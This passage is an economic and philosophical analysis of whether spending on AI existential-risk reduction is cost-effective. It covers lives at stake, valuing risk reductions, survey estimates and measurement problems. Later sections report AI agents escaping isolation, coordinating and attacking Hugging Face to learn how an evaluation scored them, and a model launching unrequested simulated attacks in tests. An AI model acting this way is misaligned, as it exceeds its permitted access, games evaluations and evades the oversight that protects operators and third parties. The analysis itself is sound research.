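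Economists more often use a model by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, in which parents weigh children against other uses of their time and money. When workers are scarce, wages rise, so parents lose more income by taking time off to raise a child. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the long-run population by an even larger percentage. If a war kills half the people and destroys half the buildings and machines, wages and wealth per person don't change, so survivors have no economic reason to have more children, and the population is permanently 50% lower.

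The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 on bed nets to save someone's life and $40,000 on capital to keep wealth per person constant. This would make humanity larger by one part in 8 billion for as long as it lasts. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, every $100 would add 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic prevention. Alexandrie and Eden leave out Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI, which is about four times as large as the bed net figure.

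They don't ask readers to take the 275 billion literally, since the model would have to hold for as long as humanity exists. Most of the 10²⁴ lives are in futures where people or digital minds have spread through space, but energy and habitable planets might then limit the population, as in Malthus's model. In that case, the extra people would make no lasting difference.

Alexandrie and Eden claim more broadly that preventing some smaller disasters is as cost-effective as preventing extinction. This depends on governments already dividing their money among risks in the way that best protects living people, so that no unusually cheap way of preventing extinction remains. That seems doubtful for a danger as new as AI. The finding still weakens the idea that only extinction has permanent effects, and it gives longtermists a reason to care about wars and pandemics that most people would survive.

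### What a donor gets from the argument

A donor may act on premises that other people reject, but Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government should not. How much she gets for her money depends on the premises she accepts. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, and shows the results under different views of what extinction would destroy. Where a view doesn't specify the number of future people, the table uses 10 billion lives a century.

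| What the donor believes | Lives at stake, including the living | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8 billion | $12,500 |
| Future welfare counts, discounted at 0.5% a year | 28 billion | $3,600 |
| Only 30 billion more people will be born | 38 billion | $2,600 |
| The risk stays at 20% a century | 50 billion | $2,000 |
| The risk is 0.1% a century after this one | 10 trillion | $10 |
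| 100 trillion more people will live | 100 trillion | $1 |

Malaria nets, which save a life for $4,000, are more cost-effective than the AI spending only if future people don't count at all. But in the next three rows, the AI spending is at most twice as cost-effective as the nets, an advantage far too small to rely on when nobody has measured what $1 billion achieves.

The case for spending can depend more on the estimate of AI risk than on the value of future generations. If the risk this century is 10%, as Ord believes, and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, the reduction is 100 times larger. Saving the life of someone alive today would then cost about $125, and a donor could justify the spending without counting future generations. Spending on pandemics is harder to justify by present lives alone. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on an online forum,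 puts the cost of a $250 billion programme at about $104,000 per present life on conservative assumptions, and gives a rough best guess of $1,000 after allowing for cheaper methods and smaller outbreaks.

Which projects a funder should choose also depends on how long she expects the danger to last. If she expects it to pass within a century or two, she should fund whatever is most likely to get humanity through it. If she expects it to continue, she does more good by funding institutions that keep the risk down for several centuries, because in Thorstad's model, removing all risk for ten centuries is worth ten times as much as removing it for one.

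Arguments from the value of future generations don't establish how much the world as a whole should spend. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments support only a minimal kind of longtermism, and leave open whether much larger investments would be justified. The best opportunities may run out quickly. Greaves and MacAskill say they are unsure whether strong longtermism, their claim that effects on the far future matter most, would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the most valuable longtermist projects.

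## Is a smaller chance of harm itself a benefit?

Suppose a road-safety measure cuts each American's separate risk of dying in a crash from 1.0% to 0.9%. With 330 million people, it saves about 330,000 lives, and very likely between 328,000 and 332,000. Now suppose an AI safety programme makes the same cut in the risk of a single catastrophe that would kill everyone. Out of 1,000 equally likely outcomes, the programme prevents the catastrophe in one. In nine others it happens anyway, and in the remaining 990 it would not have happened even without the programme.

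| | Road measure | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each person's risk | 0.1 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 330,000 | 330,000 |
| Chance of saving anyone | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| Lives saved if it saves anyone | About 330,000 | 330 million |

Someone who thought only about her own safety would pay the same for the road measure as for the AI programme. But the road measure saves hundreds of thousands of lives, while the AI programme will probably save none.

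### Broome's objection

In *Trying to value a life*, Broome (1978) argued that valuing lives through small changes in risk takes advantage of people's ignorance. Under the usual compensation test, the cost of a loss is the smallest sum the loser would accept for it. No sum would compensate a person for immediate death if she could neither spend the money nor leave it to anyone, so a project certain to kill a known person would have an infinite cost. The economist Ezra Mishan avoided this result by asking what people would accept for a small risk, before anyone knew who would die.

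Broome replies that a particular person dies whether or not anyone knows who it will be. He imagines that a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. Under Mishan's method, officials could approve the project only as long as the box stayed shut. The method would also favour a project that will kill a thousand unknown people over one that will kill a single known person. Broome argues that the victims accept a low price only because they don't know they are the victims, and that the government, which knows somebody will die, has no excuse for relying on their mistake.

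Broome thinks money is a poor way to measure death. He doesn't conclude that life is infinitely valuable or that every deadly project is wrong. If no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, he says, nobody would infer that fine weather has infinite value, only that roses are a poor measure of it.

The objection applies better to roads than to AI. The government knows that about 330,000 more people will die on the roads if it does nothing, though none of those people knows she is one of them. If a risk would kill everyone, the only uncertainty is whether the catastrophe will happen, and the government usually doesn't know that either. The exception is when someone has private evidence. A developer that had seen alarming test results and asked the public to accept a "small" risk would be acting like an official who already knew which people would die on the roads and asked them to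 accept a small risk.

Broome was also writing about projects that cause deaths, whereas safety spending prevents them. Marginal Revolution's *Why they might drum me out of the Economists’ Corp* (2006) notes that a selfish person would pay at most her entire wealth to avoid certain death, but would demand an infinite sum to accept it. The post treats this gap as a sign that the whole method fails. But in the standard economic model, the two amounts are close for small changes in risk, so the gap is not a serious problem for a cut of 0.1 percentage points.

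### Replies to Broome

Jones-Lee (1979), in *Trying to value a life*, replied to Broome that most people can leave money to their families and care about doing so, which makes compensation worth something even to a person who dies. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, accepted this but doubted that it made much difference, since people may think their families need their company more than their money. Jones-Lee's reply is even weaker for a catastrophe that would kill the families too.

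Linnerooth defended asking people in advance what they would pay to reduce a risk, provided that the risk is small. Because of the dead-anyway effect, adding up what people would pay gives too much priority to those in great danger, and may save fewer lives overall. The effect hardly matters for people who are almost certain to survive, so Linnerooth argued that analysts can value larger cuts in risk by scaling up what these people would pay for a small one. By this standard, the AI programme presents no special difficulty, because each person's risk falls only from 1.0% to 0.9%, even though the disaster would be enormous.

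*Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) uses a simple model to show where the apparent paradox comes from. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $1 million, would have no use for money after death, and currently face no risk of dying. A project would give each of them $120,000 but raise their risks of dying by an average of 10 percentage points.

- If neither knows who is in more danger, each would need $111,111 to accept the risk. The total is $222,222, less than the $240,000 they would gain, so the project passes.
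- If they learn that Ann's risk is 20% and Ben's is zero, Ann would need $250,000 and Ben nothing. The total is now more than $240,000, so the project fails.

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases, and the pair's total expected wellbeing is also the same on Hammitt and Treich's measure. Only the sum of money has changed, because a dollar is worth less to Ann once she knows she may not live to spend it. In this example, the calculation made without that knowledge gives the right answer, and the one made with it is misleading unless the analyst adjusts for how much a dollar is worth to each person.

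A shared risk avoids this problem, since nobody can learn that she is Ben. But if a catastrophe would kill only some people, those in remote places might be safer than the rest, and the problem would return.

Broome has since put his objection differently. In his lecture *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) says that a risk is bad because of what it is a risk of, and in proportion to its probability, so a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is 1/10,000 as bad as death. He still objects to adding up what people would pay to reduce risks, because a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, but he thinks these amounts are useful evidence if officials adjust them for this. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, he criticises the EPA for not making this adjustment when it valued lives in its 2023 estimate of the harm from carbon emissions.

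On this later view, a smaller chance of death is worth having, and the road measure and the AI programme do equal good to the people they protect. Broome adds that his method leaves out any value the human species may have beyond the wellbeing of its members. If the species has such value, the AI programme is better, because a road accident can't end the species.

### Before or after the outcome

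Judging a policy ex ante means looking at people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while judging it ex post means looking at how people fare in each possible outcome. The road measure and the AI programme are the same ex ante, since each gives everyone an extra 0.1% chance of survival, but they are very different ex post.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave a reason to care about prospects as well as outcomes. If two patients need a drug and there is only one dose, tossing a coin for it saves as many lives as giving it to the doctor's favourite, but the coin toss is fairer because it gives both patients a chance. Broome agrees, though he weighs fairness separately from how much good a policy does. This kind of unfairness is a weak objection to the AI programme, which lowers everyone's risk equally. It would matter more for refuges with room for only a few thousand people.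 Drawing lots for the places would save as many people as letting officials give them to friends, but it would give everyone a chance.

The philosopher Johann Frick has defended ex ante judgement with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. A parent who thought only of her own child might well choose the riskier vaccine, and Frick argues that officials can justify it to every child on those grounds. On an ex post view, the roughly 1,000 children who die each have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

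Now suppose the riskier vaccine either works for every child or fails for every child. Each child's prospects are the same as before, so an ex ante judge would still choose it. An ex post judge might change her mind if she discounts a complaint by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it. When the risks were separate, some child was almost certain to die, so a dying child's complaint had almost its full weight. Now that the children share one risk, the complaint has only a thousandth of its full weight. The same reasoning would make the case for preventing road deaths much stronger than the case for the AI programme.

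The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposes a different kind of ex post judgement. For each possible outcome, he asks what level of wellbeing would be just as good if everybody had it, and then averages those levels across outcomes. Suppose people who live score 1, people who die score 0, and the equivalent equal score when a fraction *f* of people die is (1 − *f*)². If 1% die, the equivalent score is 0.9801, which is below the average of 0.99 because of the inequality between the living and the dead.

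| | Score without it | Score with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road measure | 0.9801 | 0.9821 | 0.0020 |
| AI programme | 0.9900 | 0.9910 | 0.0010 |

The road measure does about twice as much good on this scale, because road deaths leave some people much worse off than others, and a catastrophe that kills everyone does not.

Someone who used these scores would prefer a 1% chance that everyone dies to the certain death of 1% of people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but her concern about inequality would lead her to choose the risk of extinction. Many people would make the opposite choice, particularly if they cared about future generations. She could avoid this result by adding a separate penalty for extinction, but the comparison would then depend largely on the size of that penalty.

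Ex ante judgement has critics too. Marginal Revolution denies that people's agreement in advance has the moral force many economists give it, and says that somebody just has to decide how much a particular life is worth. This is a fair reason not to treat consent to a gamble as decisive. But an official could not identify and value the particular lives the AI programme protects, so she would still need some way to account for the probability.

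### Is it harmful to be at risk?

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that exposing people to a risk harms them even if nothing goes wrong, because being safe from danger is part of their basic welfare. If so, reducing a risk benefits everyone who was exposed to it. Thomas Rowe replied in 2021 that a risk by itself doesn't interfere with a person's interests in the way a harm must. If a drunk driver passes a sleeping family's house without hitting it, the family's lives go exactly as they would have if he had stayed at home.

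Suppose a woman pays £500 in tax towards a safety programme over a decade in which no AI catastrophe would have happened even without it. On Finkelstein's view, she ‌benefited because she was safer for those ten years, whereas Rowe's view implies that she got nothing and is £500 poorer. Rowe could still call the programme a sensible purchase, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

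Finkelstein's view is hard to apply to AI because the risk may only describe what people know about a system. When engineers estimate a 1% chance that a system will turn against its operators, it may already be built so that it certainly will, or certainly won't. Suppose a test lowers their estimate to 0.1% without changing the system. If harm depends on the estimate, learning the result benefits 8 billion people. A result that raised the estimate to 20% would have harmed all those people, even though it might have led the engineers to switch the system off in time.

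Defenders of Finkelstein's view could say that harm depends on the real chance, not on anyone's estimate. But if the system's behaviour is already settled, the real chance is either zero or one. If it is zero, people were never at risk, so the programme did not make them safer.

The philosopher John Oberdiek has suggested that a risk might also harm people by taking away safe options. If someone digs a hidden pit across one of two paths, a walker who happens to choose the other path doesn't fall in, but she has still lost a safe route. This account fits local dangers better than global ones, because an AI catastrophe that would kill people wherever they went doesn't make some options unsafe while leaving others safe. Critics also doubt that the walker is worse off for losing an option she would never have used.

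The cost-benefit test can be used whether or not risk is a harm in itself. It measures what people would pay for a lower risk when they have to decide, and they can have good reason to pay either way. If an analyst who accepts Finkelstein's view that risk is a harm has already valued the cut in risk at what people would pay for it, she would count the benefit twice by adding a further sum for relieving them of the burden of being at risk.

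The answer matters more for what people can complain about. If a developer takes a 1% risk of killing everyone and nobody dies, Finkelstein's view implies that it has harmed billions of people. On Rowe's view, it has harmed none of them, though it may still have wronged them, as a drunk driver wrongs the people he endangers.

### Reduced fear

Fear is bad for the person who feels it, whether or not the danger is real, so relief from fear can benefit people even in the 990 outcomes where no catastrophe was coming. But fear depends on how large people believe the risk is, not on the true risk, and someone who thinks the risk is 50% will hardly feel better if it falls to 49.9%.

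Eliminating a risk may bring more relief than an equal reduction that leaves some risk behind. Linnerooth suggests that a person would probably pay more to cut her risk of death from 10% to zero than from 20% to 10%, because she could then stop worrying. If so, analysts shouldn't value removing a tenth of AI risk at a tenth of what people would pay to eliminate it, because part of that payment would be for peace of mind that the smaller cut can't provide. A wish for reassurance may also help explain why people in the surveys that Hammitt and Graham reviewed offered little more for large cuts in risk than for small ones.

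Safety work can also increase fear. If publicity about a programme worried 50 million people who had not thought about AI before, and each would have paid $20 to avoid the worry, the cost would be $1 billion. That is tiny compared with the value of the programme in the table, which is $3.3 trillion if a statistical life is worth $10 million, but it could outweigh the benefit of a much smaller programme. Hiding the danger would spare people the worry, but it would also prevent them from deciding for themselves how much safety to pay for.

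### Tiny chances and the single donor

A donor usually changes the probability of a catastrophe by far less than a government does. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, a donor who gives $4 million has a 1 in 25 million chance of preventing extinction. In expectation, her donation would save 320 of the people now alive, compared with about 1,000 if she spent the money on malaria nets.

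If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, and the money removes the same share of it, her chance of success rises to 1 in 250,000. Spending on AI safety would then do far more good on average than spending on nets, but she would still have a more than 99.999% chance of saving nobody.

The problem is specific to shared risks. If a cheap improvement to cars cut 330 million people's separate risks by 1 in 10 million each, it would save about 33 people and would almost certainly save at least one. Cutting a shared risk by 1 in 10 million has only a 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference, however many people it protects.

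Philosophers worry about where this kind of reasoning could lead. In Pascal's mugging, a story by Nick Bostrom based on an earlier example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile on average.

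Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argued that people live only once, and that someone who keeps paying for extreme long shots will probably end up poor with nothing to show for it. He put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a much higher threshold of 1 in 10,000. That was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, and Buffon observed that men of that age did not worry about it.

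Broome's 1978 paper describes a problem with such a rule. He supposes that people ignore a 1 in 10 million chance of death and ask for no compensation. A government could then kill five people at random in a country of 50 million and count the cost as zero. Groups of donors face a similar problem. If 10,000 people could together cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, each would reduce it by about 1 in 10 million. If they all ignored chances that small, none would give, even though each would think the combined reduction worth the group's money. They could apply the rule to their combined effect instead, but they would then need to know who belongs to the group.

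Hayden Wilkinson showed in 2022 that people who refuse to let tiny chances of huge benefits decide their choices must accept other unwelcome conclusions. Suppose a donor starts with a programme that is certain to save one life, and repeatedly swaps it for one that is slightly less likely to work but would save far more people. Each swap looks like an improvement. After enough of them, she has a minute chance of saving an astronomical number. To deny that this is better than the original programme, she must accept either that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any possible increase in the number saved, or that a series of improvements can leave things no better overall.

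Wilkinson also argues that, on some ways of rejecting such long shots, the right choice can depend on events unrelated to it. For example, whether a donor should fund AI safety might depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, because their wellbeing affects the total value of the world and how uncertain she is about it. Few people would accept that she needs to learn about ancient Egypt before deciding where to give.

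Thorstad lists Monton's proposal among the possible replies to longtermism, but doubts that such replies are enough if the longtermists' figures are right. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early work on detecting asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each. Thorstad asks whether it is obvious that people should refuse to save lives at that price. He prefers to check the figures.

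### Are the chances from AI that small?

The estimated risk is far above all of these thresholds. Shulman and Thornley explain that Ord's 10% estimate combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. They also cite Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of more than 10% by 2070, and a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. These estimates could be badly wrong, but none is anywhere near as low as one in a quadrillion.

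A funder buys a change in the risk, which can be very small. A government programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000 is above even Buffon's threshold. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion in spending, which cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, is below Buffon's threshold but far above Monton's. On their figures, a gift would have to be smaller than about five cents to fall below Monton's.

For a donor who counts only people alive today, Monton's rule would almost never change the decision. To match malaria nets, $4,000 spent on AI safety must save at least one life in expectation. With 8 billion lives at stake, that requires at least a 1 in 8 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. This is about 250,000 times Monton's threshold, so if the chance were low enough for Monton to ignore, the donor would already have chosen the nets.

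The rule matters much more to someone who counts 10²⁴ future lives. On her figures, $4,000 spent on AI safety would match the nets if it had a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of success, which is about 500 million times smaller than Monton's threshold. She could justify nearly any project with a conceivable connection to human survival, and nobody could tell a probability of 1 in 10²⁴ from one of 1 in 10³⁰. Her position is much closer to Pascal's, because it depends almost entirely on the size of the reward.

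## Can the reduction in risk be estimated or shown?

A funder valuing a safety programme would like to know how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much a given sum would reduce that likelihood. People argue far more about the likelihood, but Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion benefit depends only on the reduction. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth about the same to people alive today whether it takes the risk from 10% to 9.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. The size of the risk still limits how large the reduction can be.

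### Estimates of the risk

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so most published estimates of the risk come from asking people. The survey that researchers cite most is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which 2,778 AI researchers answered in 2023. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

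Other respondents answered a version of the question about people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The wording seems to have changed the answers. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge a similar problem with an earlier survey, in which small changes of wording shifted researchers' forecasts implausibly far.

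AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods says that another round took place in 2024 and that its results will be available soon. Papers from 2026 still compare their findings with the 2023 figures.

The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine researchers say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10%. A funder who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that individual answers ranged from almost zero to near certainty.

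Estimates also depend heavily on who makes them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The two groups debated for months, but their views hardly converged. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities answered a question that was not specifically about AI.

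| Respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power from AI | 5% |
| Safety and existential-risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100 | 25% |

People who think the danger is large are more likely to make a career of preventing it, which probably explains part of the 25%. Self-selection may also explain why the audience Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talk began.

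Language models agree much more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers give a funder little information about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same text, which may have included the survey.

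None of these figures can go directly into a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley count events that kill at least 5 billion people, but humanity could permanently lose power while billions remain alive. If half of a 5% estimate came from such outcomes, only the other 2.5% would belong in their calculation.

Even a careful forecast can be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The institute's report presented the average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" is predicting that most of them will choose something else. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected this misreading after criticism.

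### Estimates of what money achieves

Thousands of people have estimated the risk, but only a handful have published a figure for how much a given amount of spending would reduce it. Shulman and Thornley call reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points "a low bar" for their $400 billion programme, and say they would need more space than they have in a chapter to defend the figure fully.

Jones also assumes his effect size, and in his simulations spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from zero to 99% of the removable risk. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows, but a funder can't use it to work out which value is right.

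In a 2021 interview, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave its very rough estimate of $200 trillion per world saved, or $2 trillion for each percentage point of risk reduction. Staff based the estimate on a biosecurity programme, which they found easier to assess than AI work. At that price, Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution would lower the risk by about 1 in 1.25 million.

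The foundation has also long practised what it calls "hits-based giving". It funds many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few will succeed spectacularly, and it doesn't require strong evidence that a particular grant will work. This is a reasonable way to look for rare successes, but it makes mistakes hard to detect, because a funder with poor judgement would see many failures too.

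The table converts these assumptions, and Greaves and MacAskill's, into the effect of $1 billion.

| Assumption | Cut in risk per $1 billion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk (Jones's baseline) | 0.00001 |
| $400 billion removes 0.1 points | 0.00025 |
| $200 trillion saves the world | 0.0005 |
| $1 billion removes a hundredth of a 0.1% risk | 0.001 |
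| $400 billion removes 0.5 points | 0.00125 |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest. The figures are only roughly comparable, because Shulman and Thornley's programme is mostly about pandemics and Jones's figure is for the first dollars spent. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, AI work needs to remove about 0.00015 points per $1 billion to pay for itself, which it does at every rate except Jones's.

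Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends mostly on the most optimistic one. The average of 0.00001 and 0.001 is about 0.0005, or half the larger number, and making the smaller number even smaller would barely change it.

### What a quiet decade would tell us

Researchers can measure the effect of malaria nets by giving them to some villages and not to others, then comparing the number of deaths. They can't do this for efforts to reduce a risk that everyone shares, because there is no second group to compare.

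Suppose a funder thinks a programme is equally likely to be useless, leaving the decade's risk at 1.0%, or useful, cutting it to 0.9%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 99.0% if the programme is useless and 99.1% if it is useful. After one such decade, she should raise her confidence that the programme is useful from 50% to 50.03%. She would need about 2,900 such decades in a row to become 95% confident. A catastrophe in the first decade should change her confidence more, but would still lower it only to 47%.

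Time is a better test of claims about the size of the risk than of claims about its reduction. Someone might start out thinking that the risk of catastrophe per decade is equally likely to be 50% or 1%. After one decade without a catastrophe, she should give the 50% figure only about a one-in-three chance of being right. She would still have learned almost nothing about whether safety spending had helped.

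Voters often fail to reward prevention even when researchers can measure its benefits. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

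They could make that estimate because floods and storms strike some part of the country every year. A politician who funds AI safety has no such figure to show voters, so she has even less to gain from a programme that works. Voters also can't see when a programme has failed, so she has less to fear from failure.

### What funders can observe instead

A catastrophe would probably require several things to go wrong, and a funder may be able to measure progress in preventing one of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system attempts something disastrous, a 20% chance that safeguards miss the attempt, and a 50% chance that people then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1%. If better safeguards miss only 18% of attempts, the risk falls to 0.9%. Tests might detect that improvement in the safeguards, but the funder would still have to guess the other two probabilities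 to estimate how much the overall risk fell.

Evaluations of AI systems offer evidence about individual steps. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that some dangerous behaviour has become more common in tests, but much weaker evidence about the chance that such behaviour would kill billions of people.

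Test scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' general ability. A funder who paid for higher scores on such a benchmark might be paying for progress that would have happened anyway.

A safeguard that a developer adopts is better evidence of reduced risk than a published paper, because it changes how the developer's system operates. The funder still has to ask whether the developer would have adopted it without her money, and whether it would work against a system capable of causing a catastrophe. A filter that stops ordinary users from getting dangerous instructions may offer no protection against a model that pursues its own goals.

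Incidents show how systems and safeguards behave outside planned tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them.

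The incident makes one part of the loss-of-control story more believable, because many agents escaped their restrictions and worked together without permission. But the agents were not trying to seize power or kill anyone, and people discovered the attack and moved to contain it. Shulman and Thornley use near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis as evidence about nuclear war, but nobody knows how many AI incidents of this kind to expect for each catastrophe.

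Counting incidents can make a good programme look bad. Suppose 40 incidents happen in a year and companies detect 25% of them, so the public hears of 10. If a programme then halves the number of incidents to 20 and improves monitoring so that companies detect 80%, the public hears of 16.

### Spending that raises the risk

Safety spending could even make a catastrophe more likely, for example by helping developers build more powerful systems sooner. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated partly by safety, showed how to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. In 2022 OpenAI used this approach to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of one such model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the approach for ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the industry.

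Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the method, replied to critics in 2023 that companies would soon have adopted something similar anyway. He also thought that safety researchers had to deal with this simple case before they could make progress on harder ones. If he is right, the research brought powerful AI forward only slightly. His critics think that even a small acceleration was harmful, because it left less time for other safety work. They disagree about what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe.

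The same problem arises with grants to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly in the hope of influencing its approach to safety. Critics say the grant helped a company that went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. A defender can answer that OpenAI would probably have grown without the grant, because its other backers had pledged $1 billion. But if the grant made little difference to the company's growth, it may also have bought little influence over its approach to safety.

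Safeguards can increase risk by encouraging a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose releasing a system would earn the developer 10, and a disaster would cause 1,000 in damage, of which the developer would bear 100.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if released | 12% | 6% |
| Company's expected loss | 12 | 6 |
| Company's decision | Hold back | Release |
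| Expected result for everyone | 0 | 10 − 60 = −50 |

The safeguard halves the danger of the system but leaves the world worse off, because it leads the company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. If the company had intended to release the system regardless, the same safeguard would have improved the expected result from −110 to −50. Funders should therefore find out whether a developer is hesitating to release a system before they pay for a safeguard that would reassure it.

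Evidence from road safety is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that it made drivers more reckless. AI companies may respond more strongly than drivers, since some have policies that allow them to release a more dangerous system once certain safeguards are in place.

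Competition makes misleading reassurance more harmful. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. If five companies each test a dangerous design, and each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will wrongly pass it.

A funder can include these possibilities in her estimate. Suppose she thinks a $10 billion programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.005 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The programme is more likely to help than to harm, but its expected reduction is 0.001 percentage points, less than the 0.0015 it needs to pay for itself using Shulman and Thornley's cautious values.

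### The dismal theorem

Some people think that ignorance about a catastrophe is itself a reason to spend heavily. The best-known argument for this comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who was writing about climate change. According to his "dismal theorem", the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit in some circumstances, so an ordinary cost-benefit test can't give an answer.

In a list of possible disasters, each might be ten times as bad as the one before. If each is also a twentieth as likely, they add 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on to the expected loss, and the total never exceeds 2. If each is instead a fifth as likely, they add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.

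Weitzman (2009) explains in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* why an analyst who knows less about a risk should assign a higher probability to extreme outcomes. If she knows that a quantity follows a particular bell curve, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate the curve's average and spread from ten past observations, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, because the true spread may be much wider than her estimate. For an unprecedented danger, she has no past catastrophes to learn from.

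William Nordhaus, another leading economist of climate change, objected that the theorem would justify enormous spending on even very unlikely dangers. Weitzman's version uses a measure of wellbeing that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) points out that a society that judged outcomes this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however unlikely it was to hit the Earth. It would have equal reason to spend money on many other remote dangers. Econlib quotes a list from Nordhaus that includes alien invaders, "runaway computer systems" and "enslavement by advanced robots".

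The theorem also requires special conditions. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of being left with very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c* to the power *k*, so a lower *k* means a fatter tail. If *θ* is the curvature of utility, the expected loss is finite only when

θ < k + 2

With a curvature of 2, the value Jones uses, the loss is finite for every positive *k*. Nordhaus also examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that larger falls became rare too quickly for the theorem to apply. This is weak evidence about AI, because in each of those disasters the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

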